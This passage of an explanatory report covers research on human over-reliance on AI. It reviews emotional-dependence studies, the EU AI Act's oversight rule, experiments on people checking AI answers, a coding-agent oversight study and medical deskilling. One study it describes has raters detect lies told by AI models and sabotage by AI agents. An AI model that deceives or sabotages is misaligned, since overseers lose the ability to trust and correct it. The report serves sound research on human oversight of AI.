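| **Material** | 1.5 million real conversations | Real ChatGPT use | More than 1,000 difficult conversations |
| **What it classifies** | What the user and Claude write | Signs of attachment in users and messages | The model's reply |
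| **Unit** | Conversation | Weekly user, or message | Reply |
| **Main use** | Finding out which patterns occur | Estimating how many people are affected | Comparing models |
| **Can it show a change in users' behaviour?** | Only within a conversation | Possibly, if repeated with the same method | No |

OpenAI's test is the most useful of the three for a release decision, because the company can run it before anyone uses the new model. But it has the same weakness as the release tests of dangerous capabilities, because it measures a human problem through the model's behaviour. If the model's replies improved, the score would rise even if users became more emotionally reliant on the model. OpenAI would notice the greater reliance only if it also repeated its estimate of attached users.

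Anthropic's research looked more directly at users, but it was a single study of models already in use, and it did not set a level at which the company would have to act. A developer could combine the two approaches by testing replies before release, counting signs of dependence among users afterwards, and deciding in advance how large an increase would require a change to the product.

### The limits of conversation logs

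A conversation log does not show whether the user checked the answer. Suppose two people ask whether they can safely take two medicines together, and the assistant wrongly says yes. Both write "thanks" and leave. One takes the medicines, and the other calls a pharmacist, who corrects the mistake. Only the first person over-relied on the assistant, but the two logs are identical.

The study might also err by giving a severe reliance rating to a user who writes every morning that they cannot cope without Claude but gets only sound advice from it. It would probably give no rating to the nurse who pastes in a patient's instructions and copies out the faulty translation, because her conversation looks like a routine task. Its measure of reliance depends heavily on people expressing their dependence, which professionals at work rarely do.

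Looking at conversations one at a time can also miss dependence that shows only across many of them. Someone who asks for help with one small decision in each of 30 conversations a day may look unremarkable in every one. Sharma and colleagues studied only single conversations because of privacy restrictions, and they acknowledge that some conclusions require following users over time. Anthropic says that studying patterns across a user's conversations could help it design better safeguards, since its current ones work mainly on individual exchanges. But linking a person's conversations would mean closer surveillance of people who may be confiding their worst problems. Studying volunteers who share their full history would avoid much of this difficulty, though volunteers may differ from people who decline.

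Both companies are also studying their own products. Anthropic used one Claude model to rate conversations with others, and that model may share their flaws, for example by rating the same flattery as acceptable. But the company published unflattering results, and the researchers released their rating instructions so that others could apply them to other assistants. Outsiders still cannot inspect the original conversations or know what a company has chosen not to publish. OpenAI's figures on life advice became public because an employee gave them to a newspaper.

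Researchers can learn more by combining logs with information from users, because logs alone can't show how users feel. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* describes earlier work of this kind. OpenAI analysed more than 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed selected users, while the MIT Media Lab followed people's use of ChatGPT for four weeks. People who spent more time with ChatGPT tended to feel lonelier, but this may be because lonely people use it more. Engadget also notes that the MIT study had no control group.

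Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, studies that follow people across many conversations, and randomised trials. These would show emotional reliance and regret much more clearly. To find out how often people accept wrong answers, researchers also need tasks with known correct answers.

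## People checking AI answers with AI help

Experiments with known answers matter for law as well as research, because the EU's AI Act relies on people to catch the errors of AI systems it classes as high-risk.

### The oversight rule in the AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

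None of these rules apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The first date was originally 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already in use by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that installs an assistant in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before Article 14 applied.

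The rule assumes that a person with the right information and the power to intervene will catch the errors that matter. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. For example, a caseworker may understand automation bias but still have too many claims to check any properly.

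### How the complementarity study worked

Overseers may also have AI tools to help them check answers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied whether such help makes people better at catching errors. Complementarity means that people and AI make different mistakes, so combining their answers could be more accurate than using either alone.

The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions, all with known answers. The raters' tasks included checking facts, spotting lies told by AI models, deciding whether a robot's plan was safe and looking for sabotage by AI agents. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

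Some raters worked unaided. Others had one of two kinds of help:

- **Three candidates (called "Top-N"):** Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason, and the rater chose one. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence, so that raters would not simply take the first or most confident one.
- **Subtasks ("iterative subtask delegation"):** Gemini split the question into smaller parts. It answered each part several times and filled in the answer if most of its attempts agreed. The rater could edit those answers and had to supply the rest, and then reviewed the combined result.

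The researchers left out tasks on which a test model scored 70% or more, because there would have been few errors to correct. The models therefore made many more mistakes in this study than they would in most everyday work. On its own, Sonnet answered 65.3% of the questions correctly.

### Fewer corrections behind a steady average

The unaided groups answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.7% with three candidates and 64.5% with subtasks. On average, the help made little difference.

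The effect of AI help depended on whether the model was right. When Sonnet was wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% unaided to 20.6% with three candidates. When Gemini was wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. When the models were right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with three candidates and 11.5 points with subtasks. This table converts the published percentages into approximate numbers of correct answers per 1,000 questions.

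| | Correct unaided | Correct with help | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three candidates** | | | |
| Sonnet right (653 questions) | 498 | 546 | +48 |
| Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | 127 | 71 | −56 |
| All 1,000 | 625 | 617 | −8 |
| **Subtasks** | | | |
| Gemini right (634 questions) | 492 | 565 | +73 |
| Gemini wrong (366 questions) | 133 | 80 | −53 |
| All 1,000 | 625 | 645 | +20 |

The two effects nearly cancel because the models were right about twice as often as they were wrong, so a small gain on the questions they got right offsets a large loss on the questions they got wrong. If the model is right on a share p of the questions, the change in overall accuracy with three candidates is 7.3p − 16.1(1 − p) percentage points, which is zero when p is about 69%. With a model that was right 90% of the time, the same rates would raise overall accuracy by about five points. The help would then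 look like a clear success, even though raters would still correct only a fifth of the model's errors instead of more than a third. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of reliance, as in the earlier example of a hundred cases.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the person's role. If a doctor makes the diagnosis and AI advises, every extra right answer helps a patient. But if the AI makes the decision and the person is only a safeguard, agreeing with it more often when it is right adds nothing, because those decisions were already correct. A safeguard is useful for the errors it catches, and with three candidates that number fell from 127 to 71. Article 14 mainly covers this second role.

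Groups missed 10.3% of the detailed unsafe robot plans when unaided, 18.8% with three candidates and 15.1% with subtasks. With help, they were better at recognising safe plans, which would save time in a factory but would not prevent an accident.

Seeing alternatives did not help much when the model's highest-ranked answer was wrong. When another answer on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose it only 11% of the time in the lie-detection task and 16% of the time in a task about which reply a person would prefer, both worse than picking at random. The order and the confidence scores could not have misled the raters, so they probably either found the reasons given for the wrong answer more persuasive or were inclined to make the same mistake as the model.

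The subtask method was meant to give people the parts that the model was unsure about, but it often left them nothing to fill in. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it filled in all of them, so most raters were reviewing finished work. Agreement between repeated attempts is a weak sign of accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

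AI help was valuable on some tasks. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when legal or medical sources call for treating groups of people differently. An organisation could use AI help only on the tasks where it improves accuracy, but it would have to test each task first.

### Why the comparisons are observational

Shi and colleagues describe the comparisons between aided and unaided raters as observational. They recruited for each condition in a separate online study during July and August 2026, and their records do not establish random assignment. One group might have had more careful people, by chance or because of when they signed up. This is a particular concern for the robot plans, where all the unaided judgements the researchers kept came from only 11 people.

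The researchers tested each kind of help with only one model, so they cannot separate the effects of the method and the model. They also sorted the questions by each model's answer when it worked alone, which was not always the answer the raters saw. On the factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web when working alone but not when helping a rater. This may partly explain why three candidates lowered accuracy on the factual questions by 26.3 points.

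Data-processing errors also affected early results. On the cultural questions, the software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of their format, but only 0.08% of those from the subtask method. This accounted for most of the method's apparent advantage on those questions until the researchers corrected it. Problems of this kind could easily produce a two-point difference in overall accuracy. The 14 to 16 point fall in how often people corrected errors is harder to explain this way, especially as it appeared with both methods, but showing that the help caused it would require a randomised trial.

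### Confident oversight of a coding agent

The raters in that study answered isolated questions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed people supervising an agent that carried out whole tasks. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. On two tasks the agent's code was correct. On two others it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail, and on the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks.

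The participants had much of what Article 14 would give an overseer. They could read the requirements, inspect and change the code, run their own tests and question the agent. Their instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. Even so, they did not resolve 43 of the 71 silent defects that had usable results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

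Participants' confidence was therefore almost useless as a warning of failure. After the first three tasks, they saw how their code had performed. In the second round they resolved 51.4% of the silent defects, up from 27.8%, but those who failed were still nearly as confident as those who succeeded. The improvement may reflect practice as well as feedback. An earlier study, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), also found that people who relied more on the AI's advice were more confident in themselves, but failed to check the advice thoroughly and missed important information.

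More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If this holds more widely, training people to use AI would do little to make up for a lack of skill in the work itself.

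Dissanayake and colleagues used smart glasses and a watch to look for outward signs of a lapse. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish success from failure, and eye movements were not a reliable guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time was probably spent fixing the defect rather than checking more carefully. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their confidence, but mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person. A manager could ask a caseworker which claims they checked least carefully, but could not use such ratings to rank staff.

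An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. In an interview before the experiment, one person described how success has the opposite effect: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

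### What warnings can do

Many chatbots display a notice such as "AI can make mistakes". Because the notice is the same for every answer, it doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the notice prompts users to check 100 answers they would otherwise have accepted. If they have no other clue about which to check, they will check about 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, leaving about 90 wrong answers unchecked.

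A more detailed warning can change what people think of AI without making them more certain about when to use it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to see either a generic disclaimer or one of four sets of cards about the risks of language models. Some sets dealt specifically with health, and some explained how the models produce errors. All participants then viewed the same five health conversations.

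The cards reduced trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and the health-specific ones reduced it further. But they did not make participants more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Compared with similar people who saw only the disclaimer, card readers who knew more about AI were more confident, and those who disliked analytical thinking were less confident. Participants still preferred AI to a web search for emotional companionship, whichever version they saw.

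Lower trust could be an improvement, because people who understood language models least had trusted them most. But it could also lead people to reject good advice. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether participants could tell right answers from wrong ones, and the coding study suggests that confidence in a decision is a poor indicator of its quality.

Users also care how warnings are worded. The respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) mostly knew already that AI makes errors, and disliked vague statements about them. They preferred being told to "double-check for accuracy" or "verify results". This doesn't show that they would check, but an instruction at least specifies an action. A translation app could be more specific, telling a nurse to confirm the number of tablets with a pharmacist before the patient leaves.

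A September 2026 experiment with 917 people tested reliability cards and contrasting replies. Both reduced overconfidence, but the experiment did not establish that people did the task any better. The measures may still have improved performance, but a company cannot cite lower confidence as evidence of fewer mistakes. A person whose confidence in a wrong answer is 70% rather than 90% still gets it wrong, unless the doubt leads them to check or to ask someone else. In a hospital with no interpreter on call, a nurse who doubts an AI translation might have no better option.

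Risk assessors should not count a notice that AI can make mistakes as a safeguard unless someone has measured how many more errors people catch because of it. The notice is still worth having, because it is easy to add and informs the few users who do not already know.

### Confidence scores and explanations

Marking the answers most likely to be wrong would help people choose which ones to check. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI system that displayed confidence scores. When the scores were well calibrated, meaning that answers marked 80% were right about 80% of the time, the accuracy of people's decisions rose by 20%. Poorly calibrated scores raised it by only 2% and were associated with more automation bias.

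Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help people find errors. A model that is right on 65% of questions could mark every answer "65%" and be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the complementarity study, given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time and Gemini's about 68%, compared with 50% by chance. Such scores could direct attention to some errors, but many wrong answers would still have high confidence.

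An AI's confident errors are the most dangerous because people put less effort into checking when the AI seems sure. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, observed this drop in effort in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, largely because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. The same people can therefore rely too little on AI in general and still neglect to check it when it is confidently wrong, so telling them to trust it less would not solve the problem.

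The best AI confidence score for making a decision may also differ from the best one for learning. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people who saw probabilities from an over-cautious AI became better at judging their own certainty. Their average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. People who saw well-calibrated probabilities did not improve. The AI's excessive caution may have offset people's overconfidence. A bank might want its fraud model to understate its certainty when training staff, but probably not in daily use.

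There is less evidence that clearer explanations help. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared a model's ordinary reasoning with a version written for users. People found the user-centric version easier to use and more useful, but it made no significant difference to how accurately they judged answers or how often they corrected mistakes. With only 80 participants, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The result still shows why developers should not choose an explanation by asking users which one they like.

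### Keeping the person's judgement independent

In the complementarity study, unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. Always choosing the right answer when either had it would raise accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. People's errors also overlapped less with a model's errors than the two models' errors did with each other, so a human check added more than a second AI system did.

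Nobody has found a reliable way to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. Shi and colleagues tried using confidence scores, but across 260 combinations of task, score and model, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. A rule that sends only low-confidence answers to people will also miss the errors with the highest confidence scores.

Another approach is to protect people's judgement before combining it with the AI's. Shi and colleagues point to earlier fact-checking research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. In the benefits office, the AI would highlight the bank statements that bear on a claim without drafting the decision. The caseworker might then notice that a savings account appears twice. However, the AI still selects the evidence and could leave out the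 document that matters.

The office could also have caseworkers record a decision before they see the draft. Such "cognitive forcing" has reduced over-reliance in some experiments, but the effect varies between tasks and people. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three measures in a randomised experiment with 400 people, because earlier work had not rigorously tested whether such measures lead to appropriate reliance.

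Deciding every claim twice would use up most of the time the assistant saves. Deciding a random 5% twice would take much less time and would show how often the draft leads a caseworker to a worse decision. The office would have to establish the correct decision for those claims, since disagreement alone doesn't show which decision was wrong. It should also give the results to the caseworkers, because feedback is one of the few ways they can learn which drafts to distrust.

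A supplier cannot run this check alone, because the office controls the time for it and the authority to act on it. But the supplier could test its interface before the sale and report how many wrong drafts people catch with and without the AI's help. The European Commission is due to issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, and could ask for both figures in them.

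## A stress test for people given bad AI advice

In the experiments on checking AI answers, the AI's quality stayed roughly constant. In use it can drop suddenly, for example when an update makes the benefits office's assistant count savings twice. People who have learned to rely on a good assistant then have to cope with a bad one. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposed the Resilience Stress Test, which measures how well people cope by comparing their performance before and after the AI deteriorates.

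The idea grew out of a broader argument that Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) made in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*: staying effective as AI changes one's work is a skill worth training. They acknowledged that existing studies mostly measured productivity or reliance, and that direct measures of resilience were lacking.

### The loss-and-recovery curve

The mathematics comes from earthquake engineering, which uses the same kind of performance curve as some methods related to the resilience matrix. The area between the curve and the level before the earthquake represents the total loss. A hospital that loses half its capacity for a day has the same deepest loss as one that loses half for a month, but a much smaller total loss.

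Liu replaces the hospital's capacity with a person's performance, usually accuracy, and the earthquake with a drop in the quality of AI advice. The tester measures performance before the drop, which is the baseline, and again in several periods afterwards. Three quantities follow:

- **Normalised performance** = performance in a period ÷ baseline
- **Deepest loss (D)** = 1 − the lowest normalised performance
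- **Preserved function (FR)** = 1 − the average loss across the periods

Performance above the baseline counts as zero loss, so a good period cannot cancel out a bad one. In this invented example, caseworkers are right 80% of the time until their assistant gets worse.

| Period | Accuracy | Normalised performance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.80 | 1.00 | – |
| First | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
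| Second | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Fourth | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |

D is 0.5. The average loss is 0.85 ÷ 4, or about 0.21, so FR is about 0.79. The tester also chooses a recovery threshold in advance. If the threshold is 90% of the baseline, these caseworkers recover in the third period.

*Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, sorts such measures into magnitude, duration, area and rate. D measures magnitude, recovery time measures duration and FR measures area. A tester needs more than one measure because very different curves can have the same FR. If another group of caseworkers fell to 63% accuracy and stayed there, their FR would also be 0.79. Their D would be only 0.21, but they would never recover.

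### Single pieces of wrong advice

Many assistants never collapse but occasionally give a wrong answer. For these, Liu uses only the cases where the AI was wrong and compares people's accuracy before and after they saw its advice. Suppose caseworkers decide 100 claims for which the assistant's draft is wrong. They get 60 right before they see the draft and 45 right after, a difference of −15 percentage points. Someone who saw only the final decisions might blame the drafts for all 55 mistakes, although the caseworkers made 40 mistakes before seeing them.

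Liu combines this with two older ratios from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Both require people to answer, see the advice and then answer again:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

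Higher values are better for both measures. Both leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, as does the stricter count of over-reliance in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*.

Liu uses the ratios to explain how people used the advice, and treats final accuracy as the result that matters. The ratios and final accuracy are closely related when there are only two possible answers. A person who starts out wrong already agrees with the wrong advice and seldom changes their answer, so accuracy after the advice is roughly accuracy before it multiplied by relative self-reliance. In the caseworkers' example, this gives 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. For such tasks, researchers could already work out what Liu's measure shows, but the measure is easier to connect to harm.

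### A sudden drop in chess

Liu applied the measures to five existing public studies with 1,074 participants in total. Only one included a lasting change in the AI's quality. In that study, *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 100 people who knew the rules of chess each attempted 30 puzzles. On every puzzle, the player chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned whether that move was good. For half the players, 80% of the suggestions were good in the first 20 puzzles and only 20% in the last ten. The other half had the mostly bad suggestions first.

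Players whose AI got worse made good final moves on 69.6% of the ten puzzles before the change. That share fell to 20.8% on the next five puzzles and rose to 32.8% on the last five. D was therefore 0.70 and FR 0.385 (95% confidence interval: 0.32 to 0.46). Only about 8% of the players included in the individual analysis got back to 90% of their own baseline. The quality of the moves they chose before seeing a suggestion showed no comparable fall, so harder puzzles alone do not explain the drop.

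The FR of 0.385 reflects both the harm from bad suggestions and the loss of good ones, because the baseline came from puzzles on which a good AI was helping. Suppose a player working alone would find a good move 40% of the time. Once the AI failed, that player would drop from 69.6% to 40% even if they ignored every bad suggestion, for an FR of about 0.57.

Liu's protocol allows either an unaided baseline or a stable one from before the change. A hospital that wants to know how much worse its service would get if its AI became faulty should use performance with the working AI as the baseline. To find out whether a faulty AI is worse than none, it needs the unaided baseline. The choice of puzzles also mattered in the chess study, where using all 20 early puzzles as the baseline instead of only the last ten raised FR from 0.385 to 0.443.

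Ten puzzles are too few to show whether the players would eventually have recovered. But unlike most users, they found out after every move whether it was good. A nurse who hands over a faulty translation may never hear about it, so she would probably adapt more slowly. The drop from 80% to 20% was also much easier to notice than the gradual decline of a bank's fraud model.

### The cost of resisting advice

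Two of the studies tested people with single pieces of wrong advice. In one, 244 people matched artworks to their periods. In the other, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists judged from images whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. Each participant judged 24 images, and the advice was wrong for five.

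| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Right before wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Right after wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Change, in percentage points | −17.2 | −7.1 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.67 | 0.85 |

The dermatologists resisted wrong advice better, but they also ignored most of the right advice. Of the 1,384 judgements they first got wrong and the AI got right, they corrected only 139. They gave up 82 of the 569 correct judgements that the AI contradicted. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%. Following every piece of advice would have raised it to 79%. More experienced dermatologists were slightly more inclined to reject advice, whether it was right or wrong.

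The scoring may exaggerate this reluctance. The dermatologists marked their answers on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and the researchers counted anything in the middle as wrong. A doctor who moved from 45 to 58 for a malignant lesion had taken some of the advice, but the answer still counted as wrong.

The art study shows most clearly why resisting wrong advice is a poor goal on its own. Participants who scored higher on the five images with wrong advice tended to score lower on the 19 with right advice (correlation −0.42). The relationship was stronger for those whose accuracy fell least after wrong advice (−0.61). Someone who knows a lot about art should do well on both kinds of image, so the negative correlations suggest that people differed more in their general willingness to take advice than in their ability to tell good advice from bad. The relationship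 was weaker among the dermatologists.

A test that used only wrong advice would reward people for ignoring the AI. Someone who can identify half the artworks unaided would get 12 of the 24 right by ignoring all advice, including two or three of the five with wrong advice. If the same person accepted all the advice, they would get those five wrong and the other 19 right. Liu therefore wants testers to report performance with right advice as well as with wrong advice.

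Design changes to an AI system can involve the same trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples accepted right advice more often than people who saw only which features had influenced the AI. But they kept their own correct judgements less often than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared one combined piece of advice with separate advice for each type of data. The separate advice improved appropriate reliance overall, but people overrode wrong advice less often. A company that looked only at the overall figure would have chosen the separate advice and missed this decline.

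### Skill before the advice

People can also do badly after wrong advice because the task itself is hard. In the trip-planning study, 258 people each worked on one of six versions of the task, which combined three levels of complexity with two kinds of uncertainty. Average accuracy after wrong advice ranged from 20.9% to 72.1% across versions, and complexity appeared to make a large difference.

But most of that difference existed before anyone saw the advice. Across the six versions, accuracy on the cases with wrong advice was 47.3% beforehand and 45.7% afterwards, a fall of only 1.6 points. Once Liu adjusted for people's first answers, the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.119). Complexity may still make people more vulnerable to bad advice, but by much less than the raw scores suggested.

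If caseworkers are wrong before they see the assistant's draft, they need training or simpler rules. If they start out right and the draft changes their minds, the office should look at the assistant and how it presents its answers.

Some of the loss may also have little to do with AI. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays less accurately after receiving wrong advice, whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. The tester cannot separate the effect of wrong advice in general from the effect of attributing it to AI without adding a group that receives the same advice from a supposed colleague.

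### Better self-assessment without better performance

The fifth study, *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), provides evidence on whether people who know how good they are at a task handle bad advice better. It gave 249 people two batches of six logic questions, with AI advice that was right on four questions in each batch and wrong on two. After each batch, participants estimated how many questions they had answered correctly. Between batches, some received a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained any mistakes.

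Among participants who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14 after the tutorial. But Liu found that the tutorial made almost no difference to final accuracy on questions with wrong advice. The estimated effect was −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0), so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

In the original study, people who had underestimated themselves in the first batch did much worse after the tutorial, with accuracy falling from 73% to 55%. Those who had overestimated themselves improved slightly, from 46% to 51%. The researchers suggested that the tutorial might have led the underestimators to wrongly believe they were better than the AI.

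Luck is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. People who score higher than they expected have often guessed well, and they are unlikely to guess as well again. The same problem affects the improvement in self-assessment, which the researchers measured only in the 87 people who had received the tutorial and misjudged their first score. Some of them would have come closer the second time without any help. If the tutorial improved self-assessment less than it seemed to, the study is also weaker evidence that self-assessment doesn't help.

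Knowing how much they rely on AI may be more useful to people. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who judged their reliance more accurately tended to accept wrong advice less often (correlation −0.44). The researchers measured both during the same decisions and do not claim that one caused the other. It would still be worth testing a tutorial that shows people how often they followed wrong advice, as well as how many questions they got right.

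### What the scores can support

Liu inspected the five datasets while developing the method, so they are a weak test of it. The results show that the measures change sensibly when AI advice gets worse, but not that people who score well will cope better in a later failure. To show that, researchers would have to set the measures in advance, test people and then follow them through a real deterioration in the advice.

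The scores are also too imprecise to judge individuals. With five pieces of wrong advice per person, one answer changes the score by 20 percentage points. D is especially sensitive to chance because it depends on the worst period. Suppose a caseworker has an 80% chance of judging each claim correctly, whatever the AI does, and a manager measures accuracy in four blocks of five claims. Accuracy in at least one block will usually fall below 80% by chance, and D will average about 0.24 even though the caseworker's underlying accuracy hasn't changed. Longer blocks would reduce the problem. Averaging over many people would too, so the test is better suited to comparing two designs than to certifying staff.

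Dividing by the baseline can mislead in another way. An expert who falls from 90% to 60% has a normalised performance of 0.67, while a novice who falls from 50% to 45% has 0.90. The novice appears more resilient, but most patients would still prefer the expert. Testers should therefore publish raw accuracy next to the normalised figures. Liu also asks them to state the task, the baseline, the change in the AI and the length of observation, because an FR of 0.8 means little without them.

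A single test covers only one kind of failure. *Do we practice what we preach?* notes that infrastructure researchers sometimes compare curves from different types of disruption to learn about a system's general capacity to cope. The benefits office could similarly test caseworkers with an assistant that counts savings twice, one that overlooks documents and one that applies last year's rules. They might notice the outdated rules at once and miss the other two faults.

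### Knowing when the AI is wrong

The test works only if the tester knows which advice is wrong. This is easy with chess puzzles, but in ordinary work the tester has to plant errors or wait until the right answers are known.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. In the dermatology study, the researchers chose the five misclassified images at random. A real system would probably make more of its mistakes on unusual or ambiguous lesions, which doctors also find difficult, so the study may overestimate how many real errors they would catch. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors follow no recognisable pattern, people cannot tell them from its right answers. They should then follow whichever is more accurate on average, themselves or the AI. A test built on such errors would penalise people for following an AI that is more accurate than they are.

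Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the advice may change how they respond to it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who had already made up their minds were sceptical of advice that contradicted them. They felt more confident when rejecting wrong advice than when accepting right advice. A nurse using a translation app normally sees its answer straight away, before she has formed her own judgement. Liu's test could therefore underestimate over-reliance in everyday use. Testers could check by showing a separate group the advice immediately and comparing the two groups' final accuracy.

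Despite these limits, a developer could use the test before release, with volunteers and known errors, to compare two versions of an interface built on the same model. The hospital or benefits office could then repeat it with its own staff. A good result just after a course may not last. Liu and colleagues cite a review of workplace resilience training in which the average benefit fell from 0.26 standard deviations soon after training to 0.07 at a later follow-up. Repeating the test with equally difficult cases would also show whether the answers staff give before seeing any advice are becoming less accurate. This would suggest that they are losing unaided skill, which better advice could hide.

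## Loss of unaided skill in colonoscopy and flying

Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken over part of it. Bainbridge predicted it for plant operators in 1983, and airlines have worried about it for years. The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the video. Doctors already had a standard measure of how well they search: the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

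### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the AI switched on and off automatically by date, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

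Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, hardly changed, but these are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a decline.

The most serious objection concerns workload. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. The researchers acknowledged this possibility and had no data on how long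 the doctors spent searching.

One of the study's own figures fits Osmani's explanation, since haste would lower the detection rate both with and without AI. On days with AI in the same busy months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from the 28.4% they had found earlier without AI. But that difference could be due to chance, and doctors who had lost skill might also do worse with AI.

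The patients examined after the AI was introduced were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found lower detection after exposure to AI, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with so much experience could lose skill in three months. The researchers had used a similar argument to dismiss the idea that the doctors' skills had changed for reasons unrelated to AI. If experienced doctors' skills rarely change that fast, a change of habit is more likely than a loss of ability. For example, the doctors may have become used to waiting for the AI's markings and searched less actively without them. Such a habit might reverse within days, without the retraining that lost ability would require.

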